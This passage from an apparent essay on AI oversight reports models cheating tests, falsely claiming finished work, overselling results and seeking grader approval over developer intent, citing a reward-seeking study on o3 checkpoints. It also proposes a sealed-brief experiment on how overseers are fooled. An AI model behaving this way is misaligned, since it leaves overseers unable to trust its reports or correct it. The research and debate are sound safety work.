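Leike remains hopeful, partly because of recent results at Anthropic, where one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. The company's models improved a great deal on this test between May and November 2025, though Leike calls it a very imperfect measure. Simple changes to the training data brought one serious kind of misbehaviour close to zero.

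Leike argues that much of alignment research is also measurable. Researchers can calculate how much of a performance gap a method recovers, as Kenton and colleagues did for debate. Where no measure exists, they could write a rubric, let AI systems optimise for it, and revise it whenever the results turn out empty. They could also have AI try many ideas without much taste, keep the interesting results and repeat those experiments several times. An AI researcher at human level should still produce work that human researchers can read.

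In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that much alignment research looks like ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people can often check it only by thinking about it, but he expects automated experiments to help with that too.

These replies are strongest for experiments with clear outcomes. Repeating an experiment protects against a lucky result, but it won't reveal that the experiment measures the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that work that seems clear-cut contains many small judgements, such as which behaviour to look for and how to read a transcript. A reviewer can check some of these but probably not all of them. Leike's point about readability is a good reason to use human-level systems carefully while they last, but it is less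 reassuring once their successors surpass human reviewers.

### When approval is the only evidence

A model can earn approval by doing what people want or by working out what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training, will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

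To tell the two apart, the researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made models believe that the grader and the developer wanted different things. They did this by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. Stating these preferences in the prompt would have worked less well, because a capable model might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

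Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool on a coding task it could not finish without that tool. The models came from earlier and later points in one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

| Point in training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
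| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend on average across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Results changed comparatively little during training when the documents left out the grader and set users against OpenAI's leadership, so the later models hadn't simply become more obedient to whatever they read.

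The trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and is weaker on some of those tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The study doesn't show that image-generating or story-writing models behave this way, or that models do after safety training.

A record of approval can be ambiguous. Suppose an overseer approves posters on the owner's behalf and usually shares her taste. A system that serves the owner and one that serves the overseer will make the same posters when the owner and overseer agree, so more approvals won't reveal which system she has. The difference appears when the overseer is wrong or absent. An evaluator could test for it by requesting a plain blue poster from a system that believes the overseer rewards gold. In safety research, such conflicts may go unnoticed because nobody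 has an independent way to tell that the overseer was wrong.

### How far lessons from taste carry over

An oversight method's success on matters of taste is weak evidence that it will work on research. The owner can often recognise a satisfactory poster, and although she can be wrong, her considered approval is a large part of what success means. A method that leaves requesters happier has therefore achieved most of its purpose. But a reviewer's approval of a safety argument is only evidence of whether the argument is sound, which doesn't depend on what the reviewer thinks. A method that leaves reviewers happier may have made bad arguments more persuasive.

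Some failures should carry over more easily. If a system learns to please an overseer at the owner's expense even though anyone could ask her, there is little reason to expect it to behave better where nobody can ask. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems oversell their work and play down its problems, mostly on harder or larger tasks. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of cases. People caught these examples, so they show the tendency to look successful more than they show the forms of it that are hardest to detect.

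Some failures of oversight on creative work would tell us little about overseeing research. Debate may fail on posters, for example, because neither debater knows what the person who requested the poster wants. A mathematical argument doesn't depend on anyone's private preferences, and everything needed to refute it may be on the page. Tests of oversight on creative work should therefore separate mistakes that a careful overseer could have found from those that only the requester could have known about.

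### A sealed-brief experiment

The following experiment would do that. It is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it.

Each requester writes a full brief, which a third party keeps sealed, and then writes an ordinary prompt. The system receives only the prompt and produces eight drafts. An overseer who hasn't read the brief must choose one to deliver. Some overseers work unaided. Others judge the drafts part by part, read AI critiques, watch a debate between the leading drafts, or use a scorer trained on other requesters' choices. Another group reads the brief, to show how well an informed overseer can do with the same drafts.

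The requester then sees the chosen drafts in random order, without knowing who picked them or how, and says which she would use. A month later, she answers again. Suppose requesters would use 40 percent of the drafts picked by unaided overseers, 70 percent of those picked by overseers with the brief, and 52 percent of those picked with the help of critiques. Critiques would then have closed 12 points of the 30-point gap between unaided overseers and those with the brief, or 40 percent of it. If each requester judged only one draft, the experiment would need about 270 requesters per method for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 12-point improvement. It should need fewer if each requester judged drafts from every method.

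Every set of drafts should include one with a fault that anyone can confirm, such as a date that contradicts the prompt, and one that is well made but breaks a line of the sealed brief, which overseers cannot see. Critiques and debate should help overseers reject the first draft. If they also help overseers reject the second, overseers may be picking up clues in the prompt that they had missed. Letting some overseers ask the requester one question would show whether a minute of her time helps more than critiques and debate do.

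A second stage would test the argument about hidden mistakes. The researchers would train the system on the overseers' approval and repeat the experiment at several points during training. If approval kept rising while requesters used fewer of the posters, the system would have learned to please the overseers rather than the requesters. The researchers could then see which oversight methods delayed the decline and which kinds of mistake had become more common.

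The closest existing designs deal with facts. In sandwiching studies, which Elasky and colleagues trace to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, non-experts use AI help to approach the judgement of experts. In other experiments they describe, judges answer questions about a passage they can't see while AI debaters quote from it. Debate can beat advice from a single AI system in this setup, but its advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, so part of the benefit comes from giving the judge missing information. A creative version could let the debaters read the sealed brief and quote it to the overseer. That would test whether debate can convey what a requester wants, though a deployed system would first have to learn this from her.
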